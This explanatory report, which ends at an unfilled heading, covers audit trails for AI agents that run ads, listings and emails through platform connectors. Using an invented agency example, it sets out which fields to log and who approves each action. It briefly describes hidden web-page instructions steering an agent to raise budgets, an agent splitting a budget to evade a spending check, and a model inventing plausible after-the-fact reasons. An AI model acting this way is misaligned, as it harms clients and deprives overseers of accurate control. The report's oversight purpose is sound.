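# Audit trails for AI agents that place ads, publish listings and send messages: what to record and who approves

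## How agents place ads, publish listings and send messages

An AI agent is an AI model and its surrounding software, which together carry out a task by taking actions such as creating an ad, changing a price in an online shop or sending an email. Since late 2025, the big advertising platforms have been opening their customers' accounts to agents through official interfaces. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) lists Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X as offering such an interface by November 2026, and Pinterest as having announced one.

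An organisation that uses these interfaces will eventually have to answer questions from people who did not see what the agent did, such as a client who disputes a bill or a customer who paid for goods that never existed. An audit trail is the set of records that lets them find out what the agent did, for whom, and with whose approval. Its basic unit is the action record, the entry for one action with an outside effect.

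This report uses an invented example throughout. Alder, a furniture retailer, hires an advertising agency, Birch, to promote an oak table. Lee, Alder's marketing manager, approves an ad with a budget of 200 dollars a day. Birch's agent then places the ad, using the login of Dana, a Birch employee. Alder is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. Birch is the operator, the party that runs the agent. Lee is the approver, the named person who permits an action before it takes effect. Dana has none of these roles, but the login is in Dana's name, so a platform that has only the login cannot tell whom the agent is working for.

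### From a sentence to a live ad

Suppose the ad is to run on X, and Dana types, "Run the approved oak-table ad on Alder's account, 200 dollars a day, United States only." The message goes first to the harness, the software that runs the model, calls outside systems for it and usually writes the log. The harness gives the model Dana's words and a list of tools, which are named operations with blanks to fill in. The model can't contact X directly. It can only write a tool call, which is one request to an outside system with the blanks filled in, for the harness to send.

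The request arrives at a connector, the interface that lets agents read or change an account on a platform. Most of the platforms' connectors are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Before MCP, a developer who wanted a model to run ads had to write separate code for every platform. An MCP server publishes a list of its tools, which any compatible harness can fetch and pass to the model. The connector turns each tool call into an ordinary request to the platform's advertising system. According to Google's guide to its own server, the results then go back into the model's context window, the text the model works from, and the model uses them to write its answer. If the task needs more steps, the model makes another call.

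For Alder's ad, the agent might go through the loop ten times, making one call each time. It looks up which advertising accounts Dana's login can reach and which payment source on Alder's account will cover the cost. It creates a campaign, then adds a line item, which holds the budget and schedule on X. It finds X's code for the United States and adds it to the line item as targeting. Then it writes the post that will serve as the ad and attaches it. The last two calls activate the line item and the campaign. Seven of the ten calls change the account, and Dana didn't specifically ask for any of those seven.

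The text, link, audience and budget in those calls determine what happens in the world. These are the effect-setting arguments, and a person may approve them in a different form from the one the agent sends. In a sample request to its advertising interface, X writes money in millionths, so a daily limit of 50 dollars appears as 50,000,000. Alder's 200 dollars would be 200,000,000, and one extra zero would make it 2,000 dollars. X's sample reply contains the new campaign's status, "PAUSED", and an identifier that links a line in Birch's log to that campaign on X.

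An activated ad may still not reach the public immediately, because platforms run their own reviews. According to Meta's *Best Practices*, changing an ad's text, image, link or targeting sends it to review, but changing its bid, budget or schedule does not. An ad that is paused when it enters review stays paused afterward.

### What X lets an agent do

X opened its advertising connector in August 2026. *X launches MCP server* (Hutchinson, 2026) dates the launch to Friday 21 August, while *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* (Rijo, 2026) dates it to the 24th. Of the 23 tools, nine read the state of an account, two fetch performance figures, two look up targeting codes, and ten make changes to the account. According to X's list at launch, those ten create, update and activate campaigns and line items, add and remove targeting, create an ad post, and promote a post.

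The set has since more than tripled. X now documents 74 tools, including ones for building custom audiences, managing a library of images and video, and setting up the website tags that track purchases. A harness discovers new tools automatically when it connects. So if Birch agreed in August to give its agent write access, by December the agent may be able to do things that nobody at Birch or Alder has considered.

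X creates every campaign and line item paused, and no money is spent until a separate call activates them. Both activation tools are among the ten write tools, which the same agent can use under the same permission, so Birch's agent can create Alder's campaign and activate it a second later. A person has to approve the campaign between those steps only if Birch requires it. Rijo's view that the paused default keeps the most consequential step in human hands is therefore too generous, and the default is poor evidence that anyone approved the ad.

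The default also doesn't apply to ads that are already running. The update tools work on live line items, and X's instructions for pausing a line item rely on this. Rijo reported that X promoted the connector for jobs including adjusting budgets. If an agent raised Alder's budget from 200 dollars to 2,000 while the ads were running, they would not be paused first.

The agent gets access through a person's login. Dana signs in to X and consents, and X issues a token, a string of characters that the harness attaches to each request as proof of Dana's permission. As Rijo pointed out, the agent has no separate identity, so it can see every advertising account that Dana can. For someone at an agency, that may mean the accounts of a dozen clients.

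The token's permissions, called scopes, narrow this somewhat. One scope covers reading, another covers writing to campaigns and ads, and a third covers uploading media. Without the writing scope, the write tools return errors. The token expires after about two hours, and the harness can renew it only if Dana also granted a scope for offline access. X keeps one active authorisation for each combination of app and user, so if Dana signs in from a second program through the same app, the first program loses its access. These limits are sensible, but they do not distinguish Alder's account from those of Birch's other clients, or a budget of 200 dollars from one of 2,000.

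### How the other platforms compare

When X launched, Rijo placed it between Meta, which had given agents write access from the first day, and Google and Amazon, which had started with read-only access. Most of that division has since disappeared.

Google released its server on 7 October 2025, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *Meta opens ads MCP to any app cutting integration code to zero* (2026). Google's guide still describes the server as "Read-only (current release)" and lists three tools, for finding accounts, running queries and describing the data. But version 0.0.6, released on 2 November 2026, added four tools that write labels and assets (the pieces from which Google assembles ads), according to Rijo's *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* (2026). These tools are on by default. A company that chose Google's connector because the guide described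 it as read-only, and that installs updates as they appear, may now have given an agent write access without deciding to. Other firms' connectors allowed broader changes earlier. Search Engine Journal's *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads*, by the owner of a company that sells such a connector, opens with an advertising manager who has an agent pause two groups of Google ads from a chat window, which Google's own server did not allow.

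The read-only label is doubtful for Amazon's server, even as a description of the past. PPC Land dates the closed test to 13 November 2025. On 2 February 2026, Amazon opened the test to all partners with active credentials for its advertising interface. *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server* (Despins, 2026), published that day, said an agent could create, update and delete campaigns, manage account settings and read billing data. Despins is a vice president at Amazon Ads, so this is stronger evidence than a passing remark in the trade press. One of Amazon's tools builds a whole product campaign from a single prompt and leaves it ready for someone to review.

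Meta opened its ad system to AI agents on 29 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), and has kept write access ever since. Its design resembles X's. The write tools listed in Meta's *Ad creation and management* create everything paused, and a separate tool starts the spending. Meta adds that the "AI client" asks for confirmation before activation. That client is on the user's side of the connection, so the agent's own software both asks the question and keeps the record of the answer. The confirmation shows that somebody clicked or replied, but not that they had authority to spend Alder's money.

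Meta has changed how it controls which accounts an agent can access. Jon Loomer's *AI Connectors Might Put Your Clients at Risk* described the early version, in which connecting Claude exposed every client account that an agency's business controlled, and the only remedy was to tell Claude which ones it could use. In July Meta opened the connector to any developer with a Meta app. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026), a post updated on 22 September, describes rules that set what an agent may do on a given advertising account or product catalogue. An account can be read-only, for example, or require approval for changes, and an agency can set the rules for all its clients at once. Such a rule is closer than an instruction to Claude to being a grant, which is a permission that a system outside the agent's control issues and logs, stating what it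 covers and who approved it.

When TikTok launched its MCP server in May 2026, its head of product marketing, Jose Villalobos, promised that agents could plan, launch and optimise campaigns "without manual intervention", according to Digiday's *TikTok launches MCP server to let AI agents run campaigns*. Bhavin M.'s list of official servers still included TikTok in November. According to Snap's *Ads MCP*, Snapchat's connector is still read-only, with write access planned, and an administrator must approve each agent for the organisation before individual members authorise their own access.

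Anyone who can steer the agent can also use all of these permissions. Meta warns that an agent may use any scope it holds in response to malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page it reads (prompt injection), and advises against giving write access to agents that process untrusted material. Snap gives a similar warning. A request that reaches X with Dana's token therefore shows that something used the token, but it is weaker evidence that Dana wanted the ad.

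Given such differences, a careful client will specify which platforms an agent may use. Alder might allow Birch's agent only on X and Meta, which would then be Alder's designated platforms. Lawyers also use "designated platforms" for those that a statute, or an authority acting under one, singles out for special duties. The two lists are independent, so Alder can rule out a platform that the law has designated or allow one that no law mentions.

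### Listings and messages

An ad has a budget and stops when someone pauses it, but a product listing usually has no daily limit or end date. Meta's connector lets an agent create a catalogue and add products to it, and each product stays listed at the same price until someone edits the entry. An agent therefore tends to make many small edits to listings over time, and shoppers on different days see different versions. If Birch's agent lists the 900-dollar oak table at 90 dollars on Monday, correcting the price on Tuesday does not settle what Alder owes the people who ordered in between.

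Agents may also reach the same platform by more than one route. X has a second connector, for its general programming interface, which gives access to more than 200 operations under the permissions of whichever account signs in, according to The Tech Portal's *X launches hosted MCP server to offer easier integration* (2026). A complete record of what Birch's agent did through the advertising connector could still miss what it did on X through the second one.

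Messages are the hardest to undo. Pausing an ad stops the spending and keeps more people from seeing it, though it does nothing for those who already have. A sender cannot count on getting an email back once it is delivered, and a mailing can reach 5,000 customers within minutes. The closest equivalent to a paused ad is a draft. In Search Engine Journal's example, the agent pauses the overspending ads and then drafts a note to the client explaining why. The pause takes effect immediately, but the note waits until someone sends it. An agent with permission to send messages can skip the wait for a person, as can an agent with X's activation tools.

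### Audit trails, logs and monitoring

Most harnesses already produce logs, but an audit trail has different requirements from debugging logs and live monitoring. Developers keep debugging logs to find out why software failed, so they can reasonably drop successful steps, shorten long arguments and delete everything after a week. Live monitoring helps the people running the system catch runaway spending while they can still stop it. An audit trail has to be usable months later by a reader who may have no reason to trust Birch.

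*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal: an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. This requires auditability, which means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from that evidence. A company can pay for extensive auditing and still have no accountability if its agents are not auditable.

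In their example, an agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on a person's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. A log might accurately record the database query and the sent email but omit that a policy check blocked the first version, the agent reworded it, and a human approved the second. An auditor who sees only those two entries cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around one.

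Nian and colleagues call a policy undecidable when the record lacks a field needed to check it, and they show that adding more entries of the same kind does not help. Suppose Alder's contract says that no ad may go live without Lee's approval. If no field in Birch's log refers to an approval, nobody could tell from the log whether Lee had approved the ad, even if it held all ten tool calls with their arguments and times.

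Some of the evidence is outside Birch. Meta's *Activity logs* describes a tool that lets an advertiser retrieve the platform's history of changes to an account, filtered by object, time, type of event or user. Meta, which the agent doesn't control, therefore keeps its own record of the same actions. If Alder's ad had run on Meta under Dana's login, that history would presumably list Dana as the user.

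## What to record about each action

An audit trail needs one action record for each action with an outside effect. Alder's ad needs seven, one for each tool call that changes the account on X. The three look-ups do not need their own records, but their results should be recorded with the changes that relied on them.

The recorded fields should answer the questions people are likely to ask later. Birch cannot predict every dispute, but it can guess that Alder will want to know whether the agent did what Dana asked, or where a wrong price came from.

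### The request and the material the agent read

The record starts with the exact wording of the request. If the ad runs in Canada, the request shows whether Dana asked for that or the agent went beyond its instructions. A summary is a poor substitute because it may leave out "United States only". Dana's message also mentions "the approved oak-table ad". An outsider may not know which ad that is, so the record should also include the brief that describes the ad, with its version number.

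The record should also cover the material the agent read while it worked, which may include product data, web pages, emails and memory (notes the agent saved in earlier sessions). For each item, it should give the source, the version or time of reading, and a copy of the part the agent read. The record needs the copy as well as the address because Alder may change the price on its product page tomorrow. If the ad shows a wrong price, Alder can then check whether the error was already in its own data or first appeared in the agent's text. An investigator who suspects prompt injection would also examine this material.

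The agent's memory is easy to overlook. A note saved in June that Alder wants to reach Canadian buyers can affect an ad in November, even if nobody mentions Canada when the ad is created.

### The model, its instructions and its tools

The record should identify the exact model version, the harness version and the system prompt (the standing instructions the operator gives the model before any request), so that people can check what changed if an agent that has worked well for months places a bad ad. A general model name is not enough, because vendors sometimes move it to a newer model.

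The record should also identify the tool definitions. Birch's agent can change without anyone at Birch touching it, because its harness picks up new tools automatically. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets a similar test for an operator's claim that its deployed agent is the one it documented. The record of the run must identify the model, its tool definitions and each control, such as an approval gate, and all of these must match the versions in force.

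The policy needs a version number for the same reason. Suppose Alder raised its daily limit from 200 dollars to 300 on 20 November. An ad at 250 dollars would have broken the rules on the 19th but not on the 21st.

### The call, the published ad and the platform's reply

The record should include the tool call with its arguments exactly as the agent sent them, next to a readable version. Budgets on X are in millionths of the currency unit, so an extra zero is easy to miss in the raw call. An auditor compares these values with what Lee approved.

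Activation makes that comparison harder, because the call may contain only the campaign's ID. The agent set the text, link, audience and budget in earlier calls, and someone may have edited them since. A well-designed harness reads the campaign back from X just before activating it and stores those values in the activation record.

The record should also include the exact text, image and link that the public saw. Birch should store the image itself, not just its file name, because someone can replace the file and keep the name. It should also store the image's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. Platforms often resize and compress images, so the published copy may have a different hash from the one Birch sent, and Birch should keep both copies. The linked page can also change after Lee has looked at it, so the record should include a copy from the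 time of activation.

The record should include X's reply, which shows whether the action took effect. An agent may report that an ad is live when X has returned an error. The reply also contains the object number that links Birch's log to the campaign. The record should also include how the action was made, such as through the advertising connector or X's own website, because a person with the same login can change the same campaign by hand.

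### Failed attempts and later changes

A log that records only successful actions can hide problems in a run. Suppose the agent tries to set a budget of 2,000 dollars a day and Birch's spending check blocks it. The agent then creates ten line items at 200 dollars each, which all pass. An auditor who sees only those ten items has no reason to worry. If the log also includes the blocked attempt, the auditor can see that the agent may have split the budget to get around the limit.

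The original attempt at an action and any retry need separate entries that share an identifier. If X creates a campaign but its reply gets lost, the agent may reasonably try again, and Alder then pays for two campaigns. The shared identifier lets whoever investigates the double charge see that both attempts came from one request. The trail should also include rejected drafts and the reason for each rejection.

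The trail should also record each edit, pause or deletion after an ad goes live, with the time, the old and new values, and the person or agent who made the change. Birch should write each change as a new record with the same campaign number and leave the original record unaltered. The software that displays the trail can then show these records together.

### A full record for Alder's ad

The record below is invented, like the rest of the Alder example. It covers the tenth call, which activates the campaign, and shows the related entries. It also has fields for the principal, the operator and the approver.

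| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Task B-2207, call 10 of 10 |
| Time (UTC) | 16 November 2026; sent 14:02:11, reply 14:02:12 |
| Principal | Alder |
| Operator | Birch |
| Approver | Lee, marketing manager at Alder; approval A-311 |
| Login and route | Dana, Birch; X's advertising connector |
| Request | Dana, 13:56:20: "Run the approved oak-table ad on Alder's account, 200 dollars a day, United States only." |
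| Brief | Oak-table brief, version 2; stored copy |
| Material read | Alder's product data of 15 November: oak table, 900 dollars, delivery 60 dollars. Alder's oak-table page, copied at 13:57:05. No emails or memory |
| Model and software | Model M, release of 1 October 2026; harness 5.3; system prompt 14; X's tool list as of 13:56:22 |
| Policy | Alder's advertising rules, version 3 |
| Tool call | Activate campaign; argument: campaign C-5501 |
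| Values on X just before the call | Daily limit 200,000,000 (200 dollars); United States; no end date |
| Published content | Text: "Solid oak table, 900 dollars plus delivery." Image: stored copy and fingerprint. Link: full address of Alder's oak-table page; stored copy |
| Platform's response | Success; campaign C-5501 active, line item L-8820, post P-3391 |
| Earlier attempts | 13:58:40: Birch's check blocked a post that promised free delivery. 13:58:55: the agent submitted the approved text, which passed. No retries |
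| Later changes | 23 November, 09:30: Dana paused the campaign on X's website |

The entry on earlier attempts is the most likely to be missing from an ordinary log. The ad that went live was correct, so nothing about it would prompt Birch to ask why the agent had wanted to promise free delivery. The entry "No retries" is written out because a reader could not tell from a blank field whether there had been no retries or the harness had failed to log them.

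### What changes for a listing or an email

For a marketplace listing, the record should cover the price, stock, description and delivery terms instead of the budget and audience. It should include the old and new values and when the new version appeared, so that after a mistake like the 90-dollar table, Alder can work out which customers ordered at which price.

A bulk edit can make many public changes with one tool call. If Birch's agent uploads one file that changes the prices of 400 products, one record may be enough, but only if it includes the file and the platform's reply for each product, because the platform may accept 397 of the changes and reject three.

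For an email, Birch needs to record every recipient, including anyone on BCC, along with the sender's address, subject, body, attachments and time. If the email goes to a mailing list, the record should include each member's address rather than just the list's name, because membership changes. A mailing to 5,000 customers may produce 5,000 slightly different messages from one template, so Birch needs to keep either the finished messages or the template and the data that filled it in. These records contain a lot of personal data, so Birch should restrict access to them.

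In Zhao's sample records, which are also invented, the agent's log holds the recipient's address and the attachment's fingerprint. The company's mail gateway, which passes the email on, computes its own fingerprint of what it delivered. An auditor can compare the two to tell whether the file in the log is the one that left the company. The gateway's entry replaces the platform's object number, but it shows only that the message went out, so later entries should cover bounces. Apart from bounces, an email has little later history to record.

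### Measuring what a log leaves out

Nian and colleagues define measures for testing a log against a list like this. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. If Birch counts the seven changes to Alder's account as relevant and its log has entries for six, coverage is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. If the missing entry is for the change that added the United States to the ad's targeting, nobody can tell from the log whether the ad was limited to that country.

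They also measure record fidelity, because an entry can exist and still be nearly useless. For each logged action, they calculate what share of the fields needed to reconstruct its effect the log contains, then average the shares. Suppose each of Birch's entries needs five fields: the operation, its arguments, the object number, the time and the outcome. Four of the six entries have all five, and two have only the operation and the time. Fidelity is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.4) / 6, or 80 per cent. Birch has to check both measures, because the average covers only logged actions and a log that omits most actions can still score 100 per cent.

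Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of a run. Suppose the run behind Alder's ad had 14 steps in six phases:

| Phase | Steps |
|---|---|
| Lee's approval | 1 |
| Looking up the account and payment source | 2 |
| The blocked attempt | 2 |
| The new draft | 1 |
| Building the ad on X | 6 |
| Activation | 2 |

If the log omits the approval and the blocked attempt, it covers four of the six lifecycle phases, so its lifecycle coverage is 67 per cent. Nian and colleagues also use the gap burden, the total length of the missing phases, which is three steps here. A log that omits only the building of the ad has higher coverage, 83 per cent, but a gap burden of six steps.

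Neither measure reflects how much a phase matters. Lee's approval is a single step, so a log that omits it scores only slightly lower on either measure, even though Alder and Birch may later dispute that step. Calculating either measure also requires knowing what happened. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that lifecycle coverage alone does not distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that the log missed. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as open.

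### Why one missing field can matter more than many missing entries

Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if a field required to check it is missing from the record of every step in the run that could supply it. To decide the policy, an auditor needs every required field to appear somewhere in the log, and combining entries that all lack a field cannot produce it.

A single omission affects every policy that depends on the field. Suppose Alder has four rules:

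- Lee must approve every ad.
- Nobody may approve an ad that they requested.
- Two people must approve any budget above 1,000 dollars.
- No ad may run outside the United States.

However many actions Birch logs, Alder's first three policies are undecidable without an approver field. The fourth can be decided from the targeting alone, so in Nian and colleagues' terms, a quarter of Alder's policies are decidable from this log.

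The definition is stricter than an auditor needs in one respect, because it treats a rule as undecidable whenever a required field is missing, even if the other fields show a violation. Suppose a rule says that every ad must have Lee's approval and cost no more than 200 dollars a day. If the log shows a daily budget of 2,000 dollars but no approver, the ad broke the rule, whoever approved it. A missing field always prevents Birch from proving that it complied with such a rule, but an auditor can sometimes still prove that it did not.

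The result also applies only to rules that a machine can check from fields in the record. For a rule such as "The ad must not mislead customers", the record can preserve the ad's text and the product data, but a person has to compare them and judge whether the ad is misleading.

Birch has to choose which fields to record before the run. An investigator may later be able to infer some missing information from what survives, such as which agent wrote a passage, but Nian and colleagues point out that nobody can recover a field that left no trace.

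### What the standards drafts would have Birch record

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts several drafts on agents' logs. These are working documents that expire after six months unless someone updates them, so they do not bind Birch, but they are a useful guide to what software makers may build.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the most detailed format, with 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome, and links to the previous record that help reveal tampering. The August revision added a field for whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif added it because a record written afterwards cannot show that a check could have stopped the action. When a check refuses an action, the software must write the record before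 the action would have run, and it can attach a standard reason, such as a missing permission.

The draft's weak point for Alder is how it records a tool's arguments. To protect personal data, Sharif allows only a fingerprint of them in the record. A fingerprint can confirm arguments that someone kept elsewhere, but nobody can recover a budget from it except by guessing values until one matches. In the March version, for example, Sharif gave six sample records for a payment of 500 pounds. The amount appears only once, as an estimated cost, and the payee does not appear in readable form.

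Sharif allows an organisation that needs the raw data for debugging to keep it in a separate system, linked by record number. Birch should treat that system as part of the audit trail. If it deletes the data after a week, as is usual with debugging data, it will have only the fingerprints of the arguments.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) divides the audit trail into four types of record. Interaction records hold prompts, replies and approvals, and action records hold what happened at the outside system. Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and authorisation transition records show how permissions changed. A shared identifier connects them, so an auditor can trace a user's request to the call that followed. The sample action record, for an agent creating a calendar event, contains the service, the operation and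 the user but not the event's date or guests. The paper describes its samples as illustrations, so a final format could well add these.

The draft with the most formal backing comes from Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. An IETF working group has adopted it and replaced it with a successor known as AIMS. In the July text, Kasselman and colleagues require audit events to record at least seven things:

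- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorisation decision
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access or other remedy, with its cause

Zhao observes that the AIMS minimum includes the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. Zhao notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, does ask for those arguments to be logged. The omission is serious for advertising. With only the seven items, Birch could show that its agent had permission to create a line item for Alder, but not whether the budget was 200 dollars or 2,000.

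| Field | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Kasselman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | No field | In the sample action record | Required when present |
| Approver | Only a person who overrides the agent or receives an escalation | In approval records | Not in the minimum |
| Effect-setting arguments | Fingerprint only | Not in the sample action record | Not in the minimum |
| Model version | Optional | Not in the sample action record | Not in the minimum |
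| Refused actions | Yes, with optional reasons | Refusals in interaction records | Authorisation decision |

Under any of these drafts, Birch can also keep the inputs, the readable arguments, the published content and the platform's reply, but the drafts differ on where this material may go. Sharif's draft requires it to stay outside the audit records, in the separate system. Kasselman and colleagues set only a minimum, so Birch could add it to the audit events. Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer an action record to point to a tool's output by its fingerprint, and they want encryption to be available where the record has to contain the output. So if a supplier says that its log conforms to a draft, Alder still does not know whether anyone has kept this material.

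### Why the model's explanation is weaker evidence

Some developers also log reasoning traces, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. A trace may show how the model divided the task, which plans it dropped and how it interpreted a page, but it may not accurately explain why the agent acted.

Little outside the model can confirm its explanation for an action, because no outside service observes the model's reasons. An auditor can, however, compare the stored copy of a product page with Alder's own archive, and a tool call with the platform's records. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to log each request as they observed it at their own boundary, rather than as the agent reported it.

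Suppose the agent raises Alder's budget to $2,000 and writes that the client wanted more reach. Neither Dana's request nor the brief mentions reach, but a web page the agent read ten seconds earlier contains a hidden instruction to increase all budgets. An investigator with only the agent's explanation would ask Alder who had wanted more reach, but one who could also see the inputs would suspect the page.

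Saved inputs also let Birch test what caused an action. If Birch has kept the request, the material, the system prompt and the tool definitions, and can still get the same model, it can rerun the task in a test account with and without the suspicious page. Models vary from run to run, so one repetition proves little. But if the agent raises the budget in 18 of 20 runs with the page and in none without it, Birch has good evidence that the page caused the increase, regardless of what the model wrote at the time.

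Birch should still keep the trace where the vendor makes it available, because it may lead an investigator to a document nobody had thought to check. Birch should label the trace as the model's own account and keep it separate from the fields that other evidence can confirm.

### What PubMatic logs for Rise

An audit log already in use in advertising combines the two kinds of evidence. Since June, the agency Rise has been testing agents that buy advertising for a supermarket client, according to Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*. Rise uses an audit log from PubMatic, a company whose software helps publishers sell advertising space. Harry Tong, PubMatic's director of sales engineering, said the log records when an agent makes each change, all the details of the change and how the agent made it, for example through the user interface. Rise also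 uses the log to see when an agent goes outside the limits Rise set.

If "all the details" includes the old and new values, the log covers much of what Alder would need to know about the change itself. It is unclear from the article whether the log also records what the agent read, the model version or the approver's name. The description comes from the supplier and one customer, so it is better evidence of the product's purpose than of how complete its records are.

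Klaudia Smykowska, a group director at Rise, told Digiday that she can ask why the agent made a change and what its thought process was, given the initial brief. This is useful for managing a campaign. But if a model writes the answer when she asks, the answer is even weaker evidence than a reasoning trace from the time of the action, because the model may be making up a plausible reason for a change it finds in the log. An auditor should rely on the time-stamped change and the brief, and treat the answer as a lead to investigate.

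PubMatic's log does not show what each course of action cost in tokens, the units of text that model vendors charge for. Rise estimates the cost from its licence and token bills, staff time and the share of the budget spent on advertising itself. One of its executives called this "a very rough math equation". An agency that bills clients for its agents' running costs would also want a cost field in the log.

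### Does recording everything bury what matters?

A trail with all of these fields could become too large for anyone to find anything in it. An agent that adjusts bids every few minutes for a dozen clients produces thousands of entries a day, most of them trivial. Storing more also increases the amount of personal and commercial data a thief could take from Birch.

Computing time and storage are minor concerns. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a tool by members of their team that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy before it runs, and produces a signed record of the call, its output and the policy decision. The interception and check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. In the March version of the draft, Sharif estimated that 10,000 records a day would take up 10 to 20 megabytes, or at most about seven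 gigabytes a year. Those records contain fingerprints instead of content, so keeping copies of images and web pages would take considerably more space.

A log is hard to search mainly because it has too many entries, while the missing-field result is about what each entry contains. Birch can therefore keep few entries with many fields. It needs a full record for each change to an account, but not for every look-up or internal step. Each record can be about as short as the one for Alder's ad, with links to the bulky material in a separate store, so a page that the agent read for 40 different ads needs only one stored copy.

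Birch can choose the fields by listing what an auditor would need to check that it kept to each term of its contract with Alder and each rule it has promised to follow. Nian and colleagues recommend this kind of selective recording, along with redaction and encryption, to answer the complaint that audit trails cost too much or invade privacy. They concede that they have not shown which privacy measures leave enough detail for an audit.

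Alder may think of a rule next year that depends on a field Birch chose not to record. The safest fields to leave out are therefore those that someone can reconstruct from elsewhere, such as the readable version of a budget when the log already has the exact figure the agent sent. The inputs are worth the space they take up, because Alder's product page will have changed by the time anyone asks, and often nobody else will have kept the version the agent read.

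## The principal: on whose behalf the agent acts

The record for Alder's ad has separate lines for the principal, the operator, the approver and the login. A simpler log might have a single "user" field, and Birch could justify entering Alder, Lee, Dana or even the agent.

The principal is the person or organisation whose task the agent is carrying out. The oak-table ad is Alder's task, so Alder is the principal, even though nobody at Alder typed anything to the agent. The term has other meanings in related fields. In computer security, a principal is usually any identity that can log in, which could include the agent itself. Under US securities rules, a "registered principal" approves a firm's communications, which is closer to Lee's role.

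### What a single "user" field loses

| Role | What it tells a reader | Alder's ad |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Whose task the agent is carrying out | Alder |
| Operator | Who runs the agent | Birch |
| Account holder | Whose account the agent changes | Alder |
| Payer | Whose money pays for the ad | Alder |
| Requester | Who typed the request | Dana |
| Login holder | Whose token the agent uses | Dana |
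| Agent | Which software made the call | Birch's agent |
| Approver | Who permitted the ad | Lee |

The roles are worth keeping separate even though Alder has three of them here and Dana has two, because a different party could hold each one. If Birch pays X and bills Alder at the end of the month, Birch is the payer, but the ad is still Alder's. If the agent emails Alder's customers from Birch's mail account, Birch is the account holder and Alder is still the principal. If a colleague of Dana's types the next request while the agent is using Dana's token, the requester and the token's owner are different people.

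Suppose the log has one "user" field and Birch puts Dana in it. In January, Alder asks for a list of everything the agent did for it in November. Dana worked for a dozen clients that month, so Birch has to sort the entries by account number, which misses the emails sent from Birch's own mail account. If Birch had put Alder in the field instead, it could answer that request but could not find out who had asked for an ad in Canada.

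The field is even less useful if systems fill it differently. X might record Dana in it while Birch's harness records Alder, and anyone who joins the two logs on "user" would then match a person with a company.

### How authority passes from Alder to the agent

Alder's authority reaches the agent through a series of delegations. In each one, one party allows another to act for it. To retrace them, an auditor needs to know who delegated to whom, for what task, within what limits and until when.

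Suppose Birch's agent also gives a small job to a sub-agent, which is an agent that another agent starts. The job is to find X's code for the United States. The chain, invented like the rest of the example, might look like this:

| From | To | Task | Limits | Until (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Birch | Advertise the oak table | X and Meta; United States; 200 dollars a day | 31 December |
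| Birch | Dana | Manage Alder's campaigns | Alder's accounts; same places and budget | 31 December |
| Dana | Agent | Place the approved ad | X; United States; 200 dollars a day | 16 November, 18:00 |
| Agent | Sub-agent | Find the code for the United States | Reading only | 16 November, 14:30 |

Nobody in the chain can pass on more authority than they received. If Dana had typed 2,000 dollars by mistake, the agent would still have had Alder's authority for only 200. An action must fall within the limits and dates of every link above it, so an auditor checks the whole chain.

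Kühlewind and Birkholz include most of these facts in their sample delegation record, which lists the delegator, the recipient, the permission and its expiry. They also want the set of delegation records to be append-only, so that nobody can remove or reorder earlier parties. Their samples show why it is worth checking that a delegator held the permission it passed on. An agent with permission to use a calendar gives a sub-agent permission to send email, but none of the samples shows that the agent ever had that permission itself. The samples are only illustrations, so this is probably an oversight. In a real trail, an auditor would have to find out whether a record was missing or the agent had passed on authority it did not have.

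Authority also changes during a run or a contract. If Alder dismisses Birch on 20 November, every delegation further down the chain loses its authority, but Dana's token may keep working until someone revokes it. A dated record of the dismissal lets an auditor tell which ads Birch had authority to place.

A log can record every action and still not show who delegated the task to whom. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses an add-on from another company to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call to the service, but not that the first agent started the task or that the software chose the add-on during the run. Anyone who reads the log will blame the second agent, because it is the only agent recorded.

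They measure this with attribution completeness, the share of actions whose full chain an auditor can recover, and also calculate the average length of the recovered chains. Suppose the full chain for each of the seven changes to Alder's account has five parties: Alder, Birch, Dana, the agent and X. The log records all five parties for five of the changes, but only the agent and X for the other two. Attribution completeness is 5/7, or 71 per cent. The average length is (5 × 5 + 2 × 2) / 7, or about 4.1 out of a maximum of 5, which is fairly high even though nobody can connect two of the changes to a client.

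Chains that cross companies are harder to trace because each company keeps only its own part of the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records from all three agents, the traveller cannot tell which one went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

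### Why the agent appears on X as Dana

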